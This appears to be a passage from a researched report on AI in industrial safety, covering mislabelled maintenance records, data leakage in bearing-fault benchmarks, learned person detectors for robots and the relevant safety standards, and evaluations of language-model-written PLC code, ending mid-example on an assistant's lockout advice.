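Service records also contain errors about what happened. Brintrup and colleagues describe a workstation form that gave operators four choices: operator error, random stoppage, missing tool and machine breakdown. Operators usually chose "random stoppage" and hardly ever chose "operator error". The company wanted to explain production delays, not predict failures, but maintenance labels often come from similar forms. Brintrup and colleagues suggest that a company relying on these labels might have bought more spare tools to solve a problem that tools did not cause.

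The consequences could be worse for a safety model. If an operator often jams a press by loading it badly and records each jam as random, the model cannot learn the pattern, and nobody corrects the loading. A quicker reporting form might help, but not if operators also fear blame.

The train engine with the oil leak had a different problem, because the measurement itself was misleading. Topping up a leaking engine with clean oil can hide much of its wear. In a hypothetical example, an engine holds 20 litres of oil and sheds 100 milligrams of metal into it each week. Without a leak or an oil change, the oil would contain 260 milligrams of metal per litre after a year. If the engine leaks two litres a week and the crew replaces them with clean oil, the leak removes a tenth of the metal each week, and the reading levels off at about 50. An engine that wears twice as fast and has the same leak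 levels off at about 100, so a model trained on these readings would rate it healthier than the engine without a leak. A log of top-ups on the actual train would have let engineers correct the readings without riding on it.

Labelling errors also appear in real maintenance records. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,316 records from 280 wind turbines. Every record was labelled "corrective" or "predictive", yet some of the technicians' notes described routine servicing, inspections or resets. One record listed the replacement of worn main brake pads under "hydraulic systems" and left the action blank. If training data were selected using these labels, this repair would be used to train a model of hydraulic faults instead of a model of brake faults.

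Malyi and colleagues used a language model to correct the records. The model gave 71.5% of them a failure-mode label that met the project's acceptance rules. In a check of 800 records against their source text, 77.5% of the failure-mode results passed. Automatic correction can therefore make old records more useful, but another model trained on the corrected records would still learn from many wrong labels.

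### Inflated scores on bearing benchmarks

With so little plant data, researchers often test their models on public recordings from laboratories. The most widely used set comes from a test rig at Case Western Reserve University and contains vibration data from healthy and damaged bearings at several motor loads. *Advancing machine fault diagnosis* (2025) notes that the university did not create the set for machine learning and that careless use can make the results meaningless.

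The main danger is data leakage, in which the test data share information with the training data that the model will not have in service. *FreqCondNorm* (2026) reports that accuracy within a single dataset often exceeds 99% and that leakage affects many widely cited results. In bearing studies, leakage usually occurs because recordings of the same physical bearing appear in both the training and test sets. Each bearing has its own vibration pattern, which depends on how it was made and mounted. A model can learn to recognise the bearing and recall its label without learning the general signs of a crack.

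*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by training a model once and changing only the test recordings, using data from Case Western, Paderborn University and the University of Ottawa. The table gives the AUROC, which is 50% for random guessing. The ranges cover three ways of presenting the signal to the model.

| Dataset | Different bearings | Same bearings, different load or severity | Later part of the training recordings |
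|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 63–64% | 99.8–100% | 100% |
| Paderborn | 54–77% | 87–92% | 98.6–100% |
| Ottawa | 87–90% | 90–94% | 99.9–100% |

On the Case Western data, the same model went from nearly perfect to not much better than guessing when it was tested on bearings it had not been trained on. Changing the motor load between training and test, which many researchers regard as a demanding check, hardly lowered the score. A plant needs to know the score on new bearings because it will eventually replace its own.

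Vieira and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which no method could exceed 90.3% accuracy on new bearings. When the test included bearings from the training set, the measured accuracy rose above this limit. The extra accuracy could only have come from recognising individual bearings.

The Case Western comparison exaggerates the weakness of the models, because each learned from only three recordings, one for each type of fault, and nobody tuned it. In a separate test without leakage, Vieira and colleagues trained on 12 damaged bearings and used measurements that engineers had chosen for their physical meaning. The best AUROC was 85%. At a threshold that caught 90% of each type of fault, the model gave false alarms on 27% to 42% of the samples without that fault. As at the foundry, staff would soon want a higher threshold, and the model would miss more faults.

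On all three datasets, scores rose with the number of different bearings in the training data. In the Ottawa test, they rose even though each model trained on the same total number of samples. A plant that wants a better model should therefore collect data from more bearings, since longer recordings of the same few add little.

These mistakes remain common. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 bearing papers from 2025 and found that 17 split their data in ways that allow leakage and the other did not explain its split. The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were chosen at random, but earlier reviews had found the problem in more than 90% of papers. Leakage is hard to avoid with the Case Western data. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that any division of the recordings from the fully healthy set-up causes it. Vieira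 and colleagues left healthy bearings out of the comparison in the table, so the Case Western scores there measure how well a model tells one fault from another, not whether it detects a fault in the first place.

A buyer can ask a vendor which bearings, machines and sites were in the test but not in the training data. If the plant will use the model on machines that the vendor has never monitored, the training data should not have included any data from the machines used in the test.

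### Replacing or supplementing inspection

Suppose 40 dangerous faults develop in a plant each year. Scheduled inspection finds 80% of them and misses 8. A model with a recall of 90% misses 4, so replacing inspection with the model appears to halve the number of missed faults. If the plant keeps both, and their errors are independent, a fault escapes only when both miss it:

40 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8 missed faults a year

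The model's recall may later fall to 70%, perhaps because of a change in raw material like the one at the forging plant.

| Arrangement | Missed at 90% recall | Missed at 70% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection alone | 8 | 8 |
| Model alone | 4 | 12 |
| Both, independent errors | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Both, greatest possible overlap | 4 | 8 |

A plant that relies on the model alone misses 12 faults, more than before it bought the model. Keeping the inspections alongside the model limits missed faults to at most 8, however bad the model becomes, as long as the inspectors work as carefully as before.

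The figure of 0.8 is probably too optimistic, because some faults are hard for everyone to detect. Silva (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Generalize Across Load?*, tested whether models could count the broken bars in an electric motor's rotor from the current the motor draws. Broken bars add a weak signal near the 60-hertz supply frequency. At almost full load, this signal is 4.7 hertz from the supply frequency and much stronger in a badly damaged rotor than in a sound one. At light load, it is only half a hertz away and hardly differs in strength between the two rotors.

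At the loads used in training, nearly every method classified every test recording correctly. When Silva trained the models at higher loads and tested them at light load, all four methods failed, with accuracies of 22% to 40%, compared with 20% for guessing. One of them, a small neural network, also assigned very high confidence to its wrong answers. The methods had quite different designs, so the likely cause is the weak signal they all used. All the data came from one laboratory motor, but an inspector who measured the current at light load would face the same difficulty.

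The training labels can create a similar overlap. A model trained on faults that inspectors recorded learns to find the kinds of faults inspectors find. Inspectors may also examine a pump less carefully if they know the model has rated it healthy.

Suppose the model misses 40% of the 8 faults that inspectors miss (3.2) but only 2.5% of the 32 they find (0.8). Its recall is still 90%, but the two methods together miss 3.2 faults a year, four times the estimate that assumes their misses are independent.

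The plant would have trouble noticing this. A natural check is to count how many of the inspectors' 32 finds the model had also flagged. In this example it flagged 31.2 of them on average, which suggests a recall of 97.5%. The check is still worth doing because it would show a fall in recall among the easier faults. Without inspections, the plant would learn about missed faults mainly from breakdowns.

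A vibration model and an inspector may miss fewer of the same faults than they would if their misses were independent. The model runs continuously and can detect a fault that develops between inspections, while an inspector can spot a leaking seal, a frayed cable or a loose guard, which may not affect a bearing's vibration. Before cancelling an inspection, a plant therefore needs to list everything the inspector checks, including what the model was never meant to detect.

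Official advice does not always make the danger of missed failures clear. CISA's guidance on AI in OT includes a fictional assessment of a model meant to detect generator failures 30 days in advance. The only entry under "Risk" is that "equipment could be replaced prematurely". Yet the requirements include "reliable predictive failure detection", so a missed failure would defeat the system's purpose. The success measures are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness, and do not include the share of failures detected.

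The example is a short illustration of a business case, and CISA warns elsewhere that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed. But a company that copied the example would record the cost of a false alarm and leave out the danger of a missed failure. It could also meet the 15% target by cancelling inspections, and the lack of breakdowns might make this look like a success for a year or two.

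### Fewer emergency repairs and less exposure

Predictive maintenance can also prevent injuries. After a sudden breakdown, technicians may have to work at night on a hot or pressurised machine while production is stopped. A planned repair gives them time to cut off the power, drain the pipes and bring the right lifting equipment. With fewer routine inspections, workers also open guards and reach into machines less often.

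Occupational Health & Safety's *How AI-Powered Preventive Maintenance Is Improving Workplace Safety* (2026) argues that AI helps teams find small equipment problems before they become workplace hazards. The reasoning is plausible, but the article gives no injury figures to support it. Its author, Palak Sheth, also appears to be connected with Field Eagle, a firm named in the article's keywords. Better evidence would compare injuries at similar plants with and without AI maintenance models, counting injuries during maintenance as well as those from breakdowns.

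Until a plant has such evidence, it can at least compare the risk of injury from inspections with the risk from missed faults. Suppose the inspections in the earlier example involve opening machines 1,200 times a year, one opening in 100,000 leads to a serious injury, and one missed fault in 100 does. Cancelling the inspections then prevents 0.012 serious injuries a year from opening machines. If the model's and inspectors' errors are independent, cancelling also raises the number of missed faults from 0.8 to 4 a year, which causes 0.032 serious injuries, so the plant should keep the inspections. With the overlapping errors, missed faults rise only from 3.2 to 4, which causes 0.008 serious injuries, so cancelling is slightly safer.

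The decision depends on how much the errors overlap, which few plants will have measured, and on whether the model stays accurate. At 70% recall, cancelling the inspections adds at least 4 missed faults and 0.04 injuries a year, even with the greatest possible overlap. A plant could avoid most of this dilemma by deciding separately for each machine. It could cancel intrusive checks on a conveyor whose failure only stops production, but keep them on the reactor's cooling pump and do them when the pump is already shut down.

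## Robots and learned systems that detect people

A plant usually has days or weeks to respond to a worn bearing, but a robot arm has to stop within about a second when a worker walks towards it. Most factories use simple devices that react to any obstacle. In some newer robot cells, a learned model detects people, determines the robot's movements, or does both.

### Fences, scanners and the protective stop

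On the moulding line, a robot lifts each housing out of the open mould. A fence keeps people away, and a switch stops the robot if someone opens the gate. Where people or vehicles often have to pass, the plant can replace part of the fence with a laser scanner near the floor. The scanner sweeps a beam across a zone around the robot and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. If anything is in the zone, a safety controller separate from the robot's normal program halts the arm, which engineers call a protective stop.

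The scanner stops the robot for a pallet as readily as for a worker because it does not identify the object. This wastes production time but leaves little room for misjudgement.

The zone must be deep enough for the arm to stop before anyone reaches it:

depth = walking speed × (detection time + stopping time) + allowance for an outstretched arm

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. If a scanner takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the robot arm takes another 0.5 seconds to stop, a person walking at that speed covers 0.96 metres before the arm stops. A scanner near the floor detects legs, and a hand may be well ahead of them, so designers often add about 1.2 metres. The zone the scanner monitors then has to be about 2.2 metres deep.

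### When a model decides whether a person is present

Kurzidem and colleagues at a Fraunhofer institute in Munich are developing a learned person detector because they think conventional protection restricts production too much. Many robots that work near people run far below their top speed. In their test case, workers and automated guided vehicles share the floor with a fixed robot arm. The arm should keep working when a vehicle passes but stop when a person comes near.

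The scanner lets the arm move only if the zone is empty, whereas the model lets it move unless it recognises a person. If the model mistakes a worker for a vehicle, the arm keeps moving. A more cautious design would stop the arm for anything it does not positively identify as a vehicle. Vehicles vary far less than people do, because the plant owns them and can put markers on them.

Even that design has trouble when an object blocks the camera's view. If a worker steps out from behind a vehicle one metre from the arm's reach, they cover that metre in about 0.6 seconds, so even a model that recognises people instantly would barely stop the arm in time. Higher recall cannot solve this, because the camera cannot see the worker until they step out. A scanner would already have stopped the arm when it detected the vehicle. A plant can add cameras at other angles, or have the system treat any space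 it cannot see as occupied.

Detectors can also miss people because of their posture or clothing. A model trained mostly on footage of people standing and walking may not recognise a worker who is kneeling to pick up a housing, or one with only an arm in view. A welding hood or a large box can hide a person's outline. Workers often kneel and reach when they are closest to the machine, so a model's recall on ordinary footage may overstate its recall when workers are most at risk.

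The model can also respond too slowly. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and, to avoid needless stops, the system stops the arm only after detecting a person in three pictures in a row. In the worst case, it waits 0.3 seconds for the three pictures and needs another 0.1 seconds for processing. With the arm's stopping time, the total is 0.9 seconds. The person covers 1.44 metres in that time, so the zone has to be almost half a metre deeper than with the scanner. If the model misses the person in the third picture, the count starts again and the person gets another 48 centimetres closer.

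Kurzidem and colleagues record such assumptions in a description of the system's operating conditions, which also covers lighting, dust, hall layout and the range of human body sizes. Their limits on walking speed, arm speed and acceleration apply to every worker the system protects. Someone running at 3 metres a second would cover 2.7 metres in 0.9 seconds, more than the depth of the zone.

A learned detector could still make some cells safer. If a scanner stops the line every time a pallet passes, staff are tempted to shrink its zone or bypass it. A detector that distinguishes people from pallets could reduce that temptation. A camera above the cell could also detect a technician who is still inside when a colleague restarts the robot, and the plant can get this second benefit without removing the fence.

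### When a model chooses the movements

In a conventional cell, an engineer programs the arm's path, measures its longest stopping time and sets the zone to match. A learned policy is a model that turns camera images and joint positions into the robot's next movement. Engineers usually train it on human demonstrations or by trial and error in simulation. It can pick up parts that lie at odd angles, but nobody can list every path it might take.

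The cell can still be safe if its protection does not depend on the path. A separate safety controller can cap the arm's speed and confine it to a fixed space, whatever the policy commands. The zone must then allow for the fastest and furthest movement within those limits, even if the arm never moved that way in trials. A fixed arm also has a simpler fallback than the reactor, because stopping is usually safe. The main exception is when the arm has trapped someone's hand, because stopping may keep it trapped.

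Some collaborative robots work without a fence because contact with them should not cause injury. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a guide to the 2025 edition of the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, explains that these robots must stay within limits on both force and pressure. The pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and parts. An arm pushing with 100 newtons through a pad of 10 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same force through the edge of a metal part, with a contact area of half a square centimetre, exerts 200 newtons per square centimetre. If a learned policy grips the part by its other end, contact that would have been harmless could therefore cause a cut, even at the same speed and force.

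Like the model that tunes injection pressure, the policy can bring people into the danger zone more often, for example if it drops more housings than the old program did.

### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Standards grade a safety function partly by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning that a failure prevents it from acting when someone needs it. ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, though machinery normally uses only 1 to 3. For functions that act often, the levels correspond to these rates of dangerous failure.

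| Performance level | Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10 to 100 |
| b | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| d | 2 | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The reactor's trip acts too rarely for an hourly failure rate to be useful, so engineers would grade it by its probability of failure on demand. Besides a low failure rate, a grade requires designers to show that they developed the software in a controlled way and, at the higher levels, that a single fault will not disable the function.

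The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for robots' safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition instead gives a default level for each function. The default is PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop and PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop. Designers can choose another level if a more thorough risk assessment supports it. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only PL b.

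The new edition is also much more explicit about which functions a robot must have. *Warning! Explicit Content*, a Machine Design article by a robot maker, puts the number at more than 20, compared with a few in 2011. The US version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. In the EU, builders who follow the standard could presume from September 2026 that they meet the corresponding requirements of the old machinery directive. IBF Solutions' list of the main changes has no item on machine learning. A learned detector that triggers the protective stop therefore has the same default target as a scanner, which is no more than one dangerous failure per million hours.

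That target requires far higher recall than is ordinarily measured. Suppose people approach the robot 20 times an hour and the detector misses one approach in 1,000, a recall of 99.9%. It will miss someone about every 50 hours, 20,000 times as often as the target allows. To meet the target, it could miss only one approach in 20 million.

The comparison shows the size of the gap, but the two figures measure different things. Failure rates traditionally count faults, such as a relay that sticks, whereas a detector may overlook a kneeling worker without having a fault. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) refers readers to a car-industry standard, ISO 21448, for such performance limitations. A buyer should therefore ask for the detector's recall under the plant's conditions as well as its PL or SIL. Not every miss injures someone, because the arm may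 be elsewhere or the worker may step back.

### Why testing alone rarely suffices

Suppose a plant wants to demonstrate the target by running the detector and counting failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T

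To support a failure rate of one per million hours, the plant needs about 3 million hours without a failure. That is 342 years for one cell running day and night, or about three and a half years for 100 cells. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. For PL e, the plant needs at least 30 million hours without a failure.

The calculation also makes generous assumptions:

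- The failure rate stays constant, although lenses get dirty and lamps age.
- The test hours resemble future use. An hour in which nobody approaches the robot reveals nothing about recall, so at 20 approaches an hour the real requirement is 60 million approaches.
- Someone notices every miss, including those in which the worker was lucky.
- The model does not change. A retrained model needs a new record.

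Simulation can test many more ways a person might approach the robot, including ones too dangerous to stage, but the results may not carry over to the real robot cell, as the heating network in Darmstadt showed.

Redundant sensors can greatly reduce the number of approaches a plant has to test. Suppose a camera misses one approach in 1,000 and a radar sensor misses one in 20,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 20 million approaches, which meets the target. The plant can support each sensor's miss rate separately, with about 3,000 approaches without a miss for the camera and 60,000 for the radar, instead of 60 million for the combined system.

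The saving in testing disappears if the sensors fail together. If one camera miss in 100 happens because a steel rack hides the worker from both sensors, they jointly miss at least one approach in 100,000, which is 200 times the rate expected if they failed independently. Confirming that lower rate by testing the pair directly would again take 60 million approaches. The evidence for independence therefore has to come mainly from the design, such as sensors that use different physical principles and view the cell from different sides. Running the same model on two computers protects against a computer failure, but both copies can miss a worker in a posture that the model never learned.

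The plant can avoid most of this burden by leaving the protective stop to a scanner and using the learned model only to slow the robot earlier. If the model then misses a person, this reduces protection somewhat, but the scanner's protective stop remains in place. But the scanner still stops the robot for every vehicle that enters its zone, so the plant loses much of the productivity that Kurzidem and colleagues hope for.

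### What the standards say about learned components

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is the main international guidance on AI in safety functions. As a technical report, it sets no binding requirements. It notes that established functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The report, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), sorts AI by its role in safety. The factory examples below are not from the report.

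| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible factory example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions within a safety system | Person-detector that stops a robot |
| A2 | Works within a safety system without making such decisions | Model that checks whether the camera lens is dirty |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety system | Tool that helps design the stopping logic |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Model that tunes injection pressure |
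| D | Is separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | Camera that counts finished housings |

Level C is especially useful for a manufacturer. TR 5469's example of this level is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system. The injection-pressure model and the reactor's setpoint optimiser both fit this description, and general AI frameworks have no equivalent category.

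The level can be hard to judge. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) presents a model that helps operators understand a gas leak, while a separate shutdown system uses conventional safety logic. The paper places the model at level D. But if a reassuring prediction leads operators to wait, the shutdown system has to act more often, and the model's use is then closer to level C.

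TR 5469 also classifies the technology by whether known methods can make it safe enough. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III in 2024. Deep-learning models usually fall into Class II or III. For levels A to C, the scheme assumes the model does not learn after development. Unlike the EU Machinery Regulation, it therefore does not cover person-detectors that keep learning in the plant.

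For Class II models, developers should derive the test data from the hazard analysis. If kneeling next to the arm is a hazard, the data must include enough examples of kneeling workers in all reasonable variations. Small changes to a picture should not change the result. TR 5469 warns that accuracy alone is not enough, and that adding training data to address one risk can affect how the model handles others. Pictures of kneeling workers might improve recall for that posture but lower it for workers carrying boxes, so developers need to repeat all the safety tests after each round of training.

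Binding requirements are still being developed. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. Part 3 contains examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The hydrogen paper described TS 22440 as under development in October.

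Kurzidem and colleagues borrow a development process from a 2024 car-industry document, ISO/PAS 8800. Developers define requirements, collect data, train the model, test it, correct weaknesses and repeat. Their top-level requirement is that a forceful collision between the robot arm and a person be "improbable". They could not turn this into a definite performance figure for the model, and they consider it impossible to do so at the start. Repeating the steps should improve the detector, but without a figure the developers must use their own judgement to decide when to stop.

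Safety engineers disagree about how cautious to be. In an October 2025 mailing-list discussion, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, one participant wrote that anyone using AI for safety today would have to explain why they took the risk, but thought that engineers might one day have to explain why they had not used AI that could have prevented an accident.

### Humanoids and other balancing robots

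A fixed robot arm normally becomes safe when it stops and loses power, but a two-legged robot may fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The engineering association IEEE (2025) reports that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when still. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO noted that its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, while the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. Companies were already using balancing robots when ISO made the proposal.

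That proposal led to ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright, in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes robots that a person steers continuously, use in explosive atmospheres, and the handling of dangerous loads such as molten metal or acids, so a foundry could not rely on it for a humanoid that pours metal. A second part will deal with installing the robots in a plant. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the project began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028.

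In an emergency, a balancing robot needs a way to get to the ground without hitting anyone. If a learned policy keeps it upright, either that policy has to keep working during the emergency or a separate controller has to take over mid-step. The separate controller would resemble the reactor's backup controller but have far less time to act.

### What certified products can do

The clearest example of a certified learned detector is NeuraSafe, a camera sensor from the Czech company Invanta. Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that the sensor had SIL 1 certification under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. The sensor detects people in a danger zone and can stop a machine, prevent it from starting or sound a warning. Invanta calls it the first certified camera sensor of its kind but doesn't name the certifying body or report the sensor's recall (the share of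 people present that it detects).

SIL 1 is below the SIL 2 default for a robot's protective stop, so a cell designer would need another protective device or a detailed risk assessment that justifies the lower level. Cameras can also fall short of the default for reasons other than learning. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes a camera from the sensor maker Sick that measures distances in three dimensions, as a scanner does in two. It is certified to PL c, which is also below the default.

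Other certificates cover less than their headlines may suggest. In March 2025 the German accident insurer for the construction industry certified an AI camera from LUIS under its test principles for construction and agricultural machines, but this certification is not a PL or SIL rating. TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate in August 2026, but the certificate covers management processes at a research centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng and does not approve a product.

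Mantis Robotics says a safety certification allows its MR-1 robot to run at industrial speed without fences. In Rocking Robots' *safety certification for fenceless high speed industrial robot*, Mantis describes the robot as using "Physical AI", while its chief executive credits proximity detection. A buyer would have to check the certificate to find out whether it covers a learned component.

### Injuries and lawsuits

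News coverage of robot accidents often leaves the role of learning unclear. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea crushed a technician who was inspecting it. Early reports said the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box. A learned vision model could make that error, but so could a simple sensor that registers any object in the pick-up position. The accident shows the danger of working within reach of a powered robot, but it is not evidence that a learned component failed.

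In the best-known dispute, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the US humanoid robot developer Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his allegation that Figure dismissed several safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports his allegations that he warned executives the robots could "fracture a human skull" and that the company fired him days after his most direct written complaints.

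Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure weakened its safety plan while seeking investors. According to AllMind AI, a machine-written news summary, Figure denies the claims, says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and intends to fight the suit. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations, and neither side appears to have announced a settlement.

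The suit is about a dismissal, and the reported allegations include neither an injury nor a claim that a learned policy caused the refrigerator incident. The warning about skull fractures concerns the force of the robot's movements, which would be just as dangerous under a conventional program. If the allegation is true, the first remedy would be to limit that force in hardware or in a separate safety controller, since better training of the model would leave the robot just as strong.

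## Language models in control programming and plant operation

Large language models produce text, whereas the models in the earlier sections produce a number, a label or a movement. In a plant, the text can be a control program, an answer to a technician or a command to other software. An error in a control program stays in the machine until someone corrects it. A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, but a wrong command from an AI agent may take effect before anyone sees it.

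### A program with a missing condition

In each cycle, called a scan, a PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. Engineers often write the program in Structured Text, a standard programming language for PLCs, and language models can now write this code from a plain-language description. A compiler then checks the grammar and data types and translates the program into machine instructions.

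Suppose an engineer asks a model for code that restarts the feed to the example reactor after a pause. The engineer mentions the start button and the tank level, so the new program opens the feed valve when an operator presses start and the level is low enough. The old program also required cooling water to be flowing, but the engineer did not mention this.

The new program compiles because a compiler cannot detect a missing condition. It also passes its tests because the cooling pump is running in all of them. Months later, operators restart the reactor after maintenance with the pump still off. Feed enters, the reaction heats the tank, and the temperature reaches 180°C. The trip stops the feed but, as with the seized pump bearing, cannot restore the cooling.

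### How well current models write PLC code

Early results, now out of date, were poor. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) recounts that code from GPT-4-era models often failed to compile and lacked safety components, and that adding formal verification raised the success rate from 50% to 72%.

Three studies from August to October 2026 tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran each generated program alongside a reference program and compared their outputs after every scan. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and its robot subsidiary KUKA, gave the model tools to compile, test and repair its code. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the model's programs to a simulated plant in which grippers take time to close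 and a lift can leave its load behind.

| Study | Test | GPT-5.5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Program compiles (301 tasks) | 96.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs match the reference after every scan | 84.4% |
| Tu and colleagues | Checker proves at least 80% of the required properties (117 tasks) | 82.1% |
| Tu and colleagues | Outputs match the reference inside a larger plant program (65 tasks) | 65.4 out of 100 |
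| Kim and colleagues | Simulated plant completes an easy task | 84.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Simulated plant completes a hard task | 24.5% |

The hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment, which is common on a production line. GPT-5.5's programs also broke safety rules far more often on these tasks. Among the cases that ran, they broke at least one rule in 65% of the hard motion-control cases and 32% of the hard material-handling cases, compared with 2% and 0% of the easy cases, respectively. The simulator checks for violations such as conflicting commands and operation without an interlock. Each task description had listed its safety rules. A real request that leaves a rule out, like the one for the reactor, would be harder still.

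Progress has nevertheless been fast. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed about 9% of the easy cases and none of the hard ones. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so these scores probably understate what the best models can now do. But a high score on the easy cases is a poor predictor of performance on the hard ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 97% of the easy cases and only 14% of the hard ones.

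Companies already use such tools. Tu and colleagues report that internal projects cut PLC development time by 45% on average, and that one team finished the programs for an urgent customer order in a day. The 45% figure is self-reported by the projects, and Tu and colleagues do not say how many errors engineers found on site. Engineers still lead commissioning. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant whose access expands in stages from chat to deployment, with the engineer in control of every step that has real-world effects.

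### Why a program that passes its tests can be unsafe

A safety requirement specifies what must never happen under any conditions, but functional tests only check that a machine does its job under the conditions the tester thought of. A program with 20 on/off inputs has about a million possible input combinations in one scan and about a trillion over two. The typical task in the study by Chen and colleagues had one test scenario of 15 scans. They point out that passing shows agreement with the reference in the tested scenarios but does not establish physical safety.

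Test results also depend on when the tester checks the output. Of 157 generated programs that produced a wrong output at some point, 98 would have seemed correct to someone who checked only the last scan. In one of them, a light came on one scan late because the code ran a timer before updating the motion-sensor reading that the timer used. The delay is harmless for a light, but a brief wrong command to a clamp could make it move.

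Other errors appear only when equipment is slow. Kim and colleagues give the example of a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift rises without the part. The program would pass a test with a fast gripper. At a foundry, the same program could drop a half-gripped casting.

The scores can leave out functions that matter for safety. When Tu and colleagues compared outputs with those of the reference program, they excluded outputs whose names suggested an alarm or a fault, so a program could get full marks on that test even if an alarm did not work.

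### What formal verification can and cannot show

Formal verification can cover far more than testing. A program called a model checker builds a mathematical model of the code and searches the states the code can reach. Given the property "the feed valve is never open while the cooling flow is off", the model checker either proves that the code always satisfies it or produces a sequence of inputs that violates it. This check would have found the reactor error in the first version of the code.

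But someone has to write the property for the cooling condition. If nobody does, the checker confirms the properties about the start button and the tank level and reports success. In an old plant, the cooling condition may exist only in the previous PLC program or in the memory of a retired engineer.

A language model can propose the properties used to check a control program, but it may repeat in them a mistake it made in the code. Kim and colleagues describe a program that had to hand a part to a receiver. The generated code and the generated properties both required the receiver to confirm receipt before the gripper let go, but the receiver could confirm only afterwards. The program passed its checks and then waited forever. That error stopped a simulated line. If a model made the same error about a pressure sensor in both the code and the properties, the program could pass every check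 and still leave a hazard unprotected.

The properties that programs are checked against also contain errors. PLC engineers who audited the 117 tasks used by Tu and colleagues found defects in the checking criteria of 43, and later corrections removed wrong constants, contradictions and statements that are true of any program. Even after these corrections, a program passed if it satisfied 80% of its properties. With about five properties per task, a program could violate one, perhaps the interlock, and still pass. This threshold is acceptable for comparing models but too low for accepting control code.

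The checker also could not prove or disprove any of the 174 properties for programs with a common type of timer. Plants use timers for many safety-related sequences, such as running the cooling for two minutes before opening the feed. A proof also covers only the program. If the flow switch is stuck in the "flowing" position, the code can satisfy the property while the reactor has no cooling.

A general checklist can prompt engineers to look for missing requirements. Tu and colleagues use one that covers commands that must never occur together, dangerous actuator positions during alarms, and control based on a faulty sensor. Such a checklist cannot show that a particular reactor needs cooling before feed, which engineers have to learn from an analysis of the process. A plant can also limit the damage by keeping generated code out of the trip and the guard interlocks. A condition missing from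 that code then triggers these protections more often but does not disable them.

### Answers for operators and technicians

Before repairing a machine, a technician must isolate it by cutting off and locking every energy source and releasing any remaining energy. Suppose a technician asks an AI assistant how to replace a leaking hose on a moulding machine. The assistant finds a manual and replies with four steps: stop the pump, lock the main switch, open the guard and loosen the hose.

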